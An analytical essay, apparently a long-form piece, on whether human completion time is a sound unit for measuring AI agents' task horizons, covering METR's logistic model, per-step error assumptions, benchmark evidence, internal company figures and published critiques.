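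The model gives each AI system an ability α and each task a difficulty θ. The probability P that a system completes a task depends on the gap between them:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − βθ.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and β sets how strongly difficulty affects those odds. If β is 1, a system with an ability of 2 completes tasks of difficulty 0 88% of the time, tasks of difficulty 2 half the time, and tasks of difficulty 4 12% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the results together. A task that only the strongest systems complete gets a high difficulty, even if people do it quickly.

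The model then treats a task's difficulty as the sum of a value that depends on its human time, an adjustment for its family, and an adjustment for the task itself. Families are groups of similar tasks, such as looking up facts on Wikipedia, and METR's set has 79 of them. Nguyen and Fithian let the value for human time follow any smooth curve that never falls as human time increases, whereas METR uses a straight line in the logarithm of human time. To predict success on a new task of a given length, they average over the difficulties that tasks of that length can have.

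The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A constant error rate per human minute fits very badly over a range of task lengths where longer tasks are about as difficult for the agent as shorter ones. Suppose an agent completes 60% of two-minute tasks. A 30-minute task is fifteen times as long, so the per-step error model predicts a success rate of 0.6^15, or about 0.05%. If the two kinds of task are about equally difficult, the agent will complete close to 60% of both.

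To check that the curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. On average, the curved model scored better than a straight-line model on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the two models gave nearly the same success rates, so the flat stretch changes the history of time horizons more than current estimates.

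The time people spend reading instructions could contribute to the flat stretch, but only if it varies between tasks. Suppose every task takes 5 minutes to read. Tasks with 1 and 10 minutes of actual work would then take 6 and 15 minutes in total. A tenfold difference in work becomes a 2.5-fold difference in time, so difficulty would rise more steeply with human time. But if instructions vary in length, two tasks with the same amount of work can take 5 and 15 minutes, and many such pairs would flatten the curve.

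Human time also predicts difficulty less well within METR's individual task collections than across all of them combined. The LessWrong user chelsea 1 reports that, in METR's original set, human time accounts for 27% of the variation in AI difficulty among the single-step tasks and 48% among the 97 software tasks. The figure for the machine-learning research tasks is 1%, but this means little because they all take about eight hours, and a narrow range of lengths weakens any correlation. The software tasks range from one minute to 30 hours, so human time leaves about half the variation unexplained even over a wide range.

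### Repeated runs of the same task

Each AI system attempted each task several times. If human time determined the chance of success, a system with a one-hour horizon would have a 50% chance on every one-hour task, and six independent runs would all succeed or all fail only 3% of the time. Such unanimous results would be more common on tasks that are very easy or very hard for the system. Across all tasks, Nguyen and Fithian calculate that a model using human time alone predicts unanimous results for about 60% of system-task pairs, but the actual figure was 83%.

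Tasks that take humans the same time therefore differ in ways that affect whether AI systems complete them. A 50% success rate on one-hour tasks largely reflects a mix of tasks that a system almost always completes and tasks that it almost always fails. If a system always completed half of the tasks and never completed the rest, the fitted error rate would still be 1.15% per human minute, but no minute of work would carry that risk because the outcome would depend on which task the system got.

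This affects how much retrying helps. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 97%. In the extreme case, that chance stays at 50%.

Some of the missing differences affect all systems, for example when a task depends on a badly documented program. Others affect only some systems, because one may have had more training with a particular tool. Nguyen and Fithian include a separate term for the similarity between repeated runs, since one ability value per system and one difficulty value per task don't fully describe how a given system does on a given task. The 83% figure alone doesn't show how much each kind of difference contributes.

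Tasks also differ in what Kwa and colleagues call messiness, which affects AI systems generally. They scored the longer tasks on 16 properties common in real work, such as whether the environment changes while the agent is working. For each additional point of messiness, success rates were about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain.

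One of these properties matters for the per-step error model. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage Witkin quotes, that very few of their tasks penalize a single mistake, whereas the formula p^n assumes that any mistake makes the task fail. An error rate fitted to METR's tasks therefore mostly measures mistakes the agent failed to repair, so it could be much too low for work in which the first mistake can't be undone.

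### Videos, computer use and freelance jobs

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the analysis beyond METR's own tasks to nine existing benchmarks. Many of these publish only an overall score for each AI system. For these, METR assumes that success declines with task length as it does on its own tasks, where doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and calculates the horizon that would produce the published score.

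In early 2025, the best systems' horizons for mathematics competitions, science questions and programming were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes. Their horizons for computer use, where agents operate websites and desktop applications, were 40 to 100 times shorter. If an agent has a 100-minute horizon for software and a two-minute horizon for computer use, a constant hazard implies error rates per human minute of 0.7% for software and 29% for computer use. Horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for software, but were roughly two years behind.

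Poor perception explains part of the gap. The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of the failures examined on that desktop benchmark to inaccurate mouse clicks. However, agents also had short horizons on WebArena, a web benchmark where they can read a text version of each page. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because METR had no results for individual OSWorld tasks and could not check whether success there declines with human time at the assumed rate.

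The length of a video has little effect on how accurately models answer questions about it. On the benchmark Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If every two minutes of video added the same risk of a wrong answer, accuracy on half-hour videos would fall to about the level of guessing. METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much of each video is needed to answer the question. Doubling the length of the relevant parts lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, a change that chance could explain.

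METR suggests that questions about longer videos don't require more fundamental steps, because a question usually concerns a few moments however long the video is. Video length is also a poor substitute for human time, since a person can skip through an hour of footage in a few minutes. The result is therefore a reason to be cautious about using input size as n, but it isn't direct evidence that human time fails to track difficulty for videos. METR could not find completion times that would show whether it does.

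Price can also fail to track difficulty for AI agents. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, each with the price a client offered. METR found no significant relationship between a job's price range and the success rate of OpenAI's model o1. Kwa wrote in METR's January post that price should be a decent guide to engineers' hours and that he still didn't know why it failed to predict success. Clients may pay more for urgency or scarce skills, and jobs that take equally long may differ in difficulty for AI. These explanations are hard to separate without completion times for the jobs.

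How well human time predicts success can also depend on the AI system. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, human time seemed to predict success well for the older GPT-4 Turbo but poorly for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a system answers almost everything correctly, its few errors may come from ambiguous questions or gaps in its knowledge, which have little to do with how long a question takes a person. Human minutes then cannot serve as a common unit for both systems, even on the same questions.

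The most general evidence comes from ordinary jobs. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens et al., 2026) used thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on labor-market tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the study found that human time poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

When task length is only weakly related to failure, small changes in performance change the time horizon a lot. Suppose a system's success rate rises from 45% to 55% at every length near its horizon. If doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8, the 50% horizon becomes 1.6 times as long. If that factor is only 1.1, the horizon becomes more than 18 times as long. METR therefore excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if the factor is below 1.28 for more than half of the systems. For such benchmarks, it recommends reporting the percentage of tasks completed.

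### Work inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to publish agents' success rates on the companies' own work, which is messier than most benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents affect research at the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed without human help, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person.

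The first two rows of the table give these estimates. The last two rows come from fitting the type of logistic curve METR uses through both success rates, treating the groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
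| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

A constant error rate per human minute doesn't match these results. Given October's 46% success rate at three hours, it would predict 21% at six hours, but the agents managed 35%. It would also put the 80% horizon at 52 minutes, three times as long as the logistic curve does. Agents seem to fail fairly often even on short tasks, but less often on long ones than p^n predicts. Two groups of tasks aren't enough to determine the whole curve, and the 80% horizons are far below the task lengths in the table.

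Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares company figures with benchmark results at the 80% level. He starts from an estimate that the best models in September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. This is 133 times the horizon he gives for work inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google (about 9 minutes). He takes Google's data from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's 12 minutes is reasonably close to the 17 minutes in the table.

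Much of the difference between 12 minutes and 26.7 hours comes from comparing different models. When Naam compares each company's internal horizon with the benchmark estimate for the same model, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, which are still large. The benchmark figures are also estimates, which Naam derives from an index of general AI capability, not from running the models on METR's tasks.

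The choice of an 80% success rate also affects the apparent rate of progress, because an agent can become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. In the table, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, while the 80% horizon grew by a factor of about 1.3. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than prominent forecasts implied.

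Several things could make internal horizons shorter than benchmark horizons. If OpenAI's estimates of human time refer to its own staff, they are closer to the times of METR's maintainers than to those of its contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long. That difference could account for much of a 33-fold gap. Some assignments may also be impossible or too vague to complete, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Real assignments are also harder to check automatically, and finishing without human help may be a stricter requirement than passing a benchmark's tests.

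Success also varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of models, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. If both tasks took people equally long, the hazard per human minute would be about six times as high for writing the code. Anyone predicting an agent's success would need to know the type of task as well as its length.

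### Two critiques and METR's replies

In *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, Scholl (2025) argues that difficulty isn't a single quantity that time can measure. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three years to sail the Northwest Passage. Scholl asks whether it makes sense to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand, finding the laws of electromagnetism and persuading a head of state to end a war are difficult in different ways, and Scholl doubts that we can compare them in hours.

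Scholl thinks that limiting the comparison to software doesn't remove the problem, because software engineering ranges from making a web page to inventing a new kind of neural network. Scholl also describes a "benchmark bias". A benchmark needs tasks with precise criteria for success, and problems with known criteria tend to be easier than problems without them. Companies can also train models on those criteria. Benchmarks would then overstate ability on the kind of work where ability matters most.

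One commenter on the post defends time horizons as an empirical trend that can be useful without a theory behind it. Another, who co-wrote METR's original study, points to its tests of whether the results hold for other kinds of tasks, including messier ones. Horizons were shorter on messier tasks but grew at a similar pace. Scholl considers these tests too narrow to show that the benchmark can predict when AI will transform the world.

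The defence supports the trend in horizons better than it supports minutes as a unit. Horizons could double steadily for years even if human time predicted success only on average and only for software. Using minutes as n requires human time to be a more reliable predictor, because the formula has to predict success on a particular task, or on a new set of tasks with a different mix of difficulties.

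In his post for METR, Kwa doesn't answer Scholl directly, but he accepts much of Scholl's argument. He writes that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude and that the measure doesn't apply to every collection of tasks. He also agrees that benchmarks can overstate what AI systems can do. Any task that a program can grade can become training material, so avoiding this bias would require tasks more realistic than those AI companies build for training. He still defends the long-run pace of improvement on software and research tasks, but regards any particular model's horizon as much less certain.

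Witkin focuses on how METR collected its data. He objects that roughly three people per task, mostly recruited through METR's professional network, cannot represent programmers in general. METR also paid them by the hour, so slow workers earned more, although a bonus for the fastest person on each task rewarded speed. Someone earning $75 an hour on a task that takes four hours on average would lose $75 by finishing an hour sooner, and the bonus is $300. Unless they have other paid work to start on, finishing an hour sooner is worthwhile only if it raises their chance of being fastest by more than 25 percentage points.

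Witkin gives another reason why a task's difficulty for AI can differ from its human time. About a third of the tasks in the collection from which METR drew its 97 software tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. A memorised solution makes a task easy for an AI system, but a person who has never seen it still needs the full time. This affects only some tasks, so it doesn't cancel out as a uniform error in human times would.

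He argues that such uneven errors undermine METR's doubling times as well as the horizons. Long tasks might take experts much less time, he says, in which case growth would be slower than METR reports. METR did not comment on the article. Kwa's general answer is that METR's tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even an error related to length would have little effect on the long-run doubling time. This supports the trend more than individual horizons, and it doesn't address memorised solutions.

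A reader replying on Transformer, which published the article, points out that similar trends appear in other domains. Witkin responds that the benchmarks in those domains have the same faults, because annotators estimated many of the human times and companies train their models for all of these benchmarks. He maintains that the graph should not change anyone's beliefs about how fast AI is improving.

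This judgment of the unit goes too far. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time strongly predicts success across METR's software tasks, despite the flat stretch. The recorded times also predicted how AI systems would do on task families left out of the fit, which they could not have done if they were mostly noise. But human time can be a useful measure of difficulty without every minute being equally risky.

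### Ability on an inferred scale

Another commenter on Scholl's post proposes rating agents and tasks the way chess federations rate players, where an agent's failure counts as a win for the task. This is close to item-response theory. It doesn't require knowing how long a task takes people, because the difficulty ratings come entirely from the AI systems' results.

Nguyen and Fithian suggest reporting the inferred ability α when there is doubt about what human time measures. They stretched and shifted their ability estimates to fit METR's scale, and the results were almost identical to METR's published horizons. Their own corrected horizons were further from METR's. METR's straight-line method may therefore be measuring this kind of ability, even though it reports results in minutes.

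Epoch AI already publishes a scale of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On this index, o1 scores 142.7 and o3, released four months later, scores 147.1. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The index can include benchmarks that lack human completion times, but the 4.4-point gain from o1 to o3 has no obvious meaning outside the index.

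Such a scale is useful for ranking systems and for predicting which existing tasks they can complete. It can't provide n in p^n because difficulties don't add when tasks are joined. Suppose an agent has to complete two independent tasks, each with a difficulty of 0, and β is 1. The last column gives the difficulty of a single task that would be as hard for that agent as the pair.

| Agent's ability | Success on each task | Success on both | Equivalent difficulty |
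|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 78% | 0.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 1.1 |
| −2 | 12% | 1.4% | 2.2 |

Adding the difficulties gives 0 + 0 = 0, which would mean that doing both tasks is no harder than doing one. The equivalent difficulty also depends on the agent, so no rule based only on the tasks' difficulties could be right for all three agents.

Adding difficulties is meaningless in any case, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Raising every ability and every difficulty by 10 leaves all single-task predictions unchanged. But the two difficulties now add up to 20, so the agent in the first row, whose ability is now 12, would have a 0.03% chance of completing both tasks. The number of steps n in p^n, by contrast, has a fixed zero, because a task with no steps can't fail.

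Converting difficulties into lengths with u = −ln S, where S is an agent's success rate, gives lengths that depend on the agent. For example, an agent with an ability of 2 succeeds 88% of the time on a task of difficulty 0 and 50% of the time on a task of difficulty 2, which makes the harder task 5.5 times as long. An agent with an ability of 0 succeeds 50% and 12% of the time on the same tasks, which makes the harder one only 3.1 times as long. If the item-response model is right, these agents fail the proportional-hazards test, and no single number of steps per task fits both.
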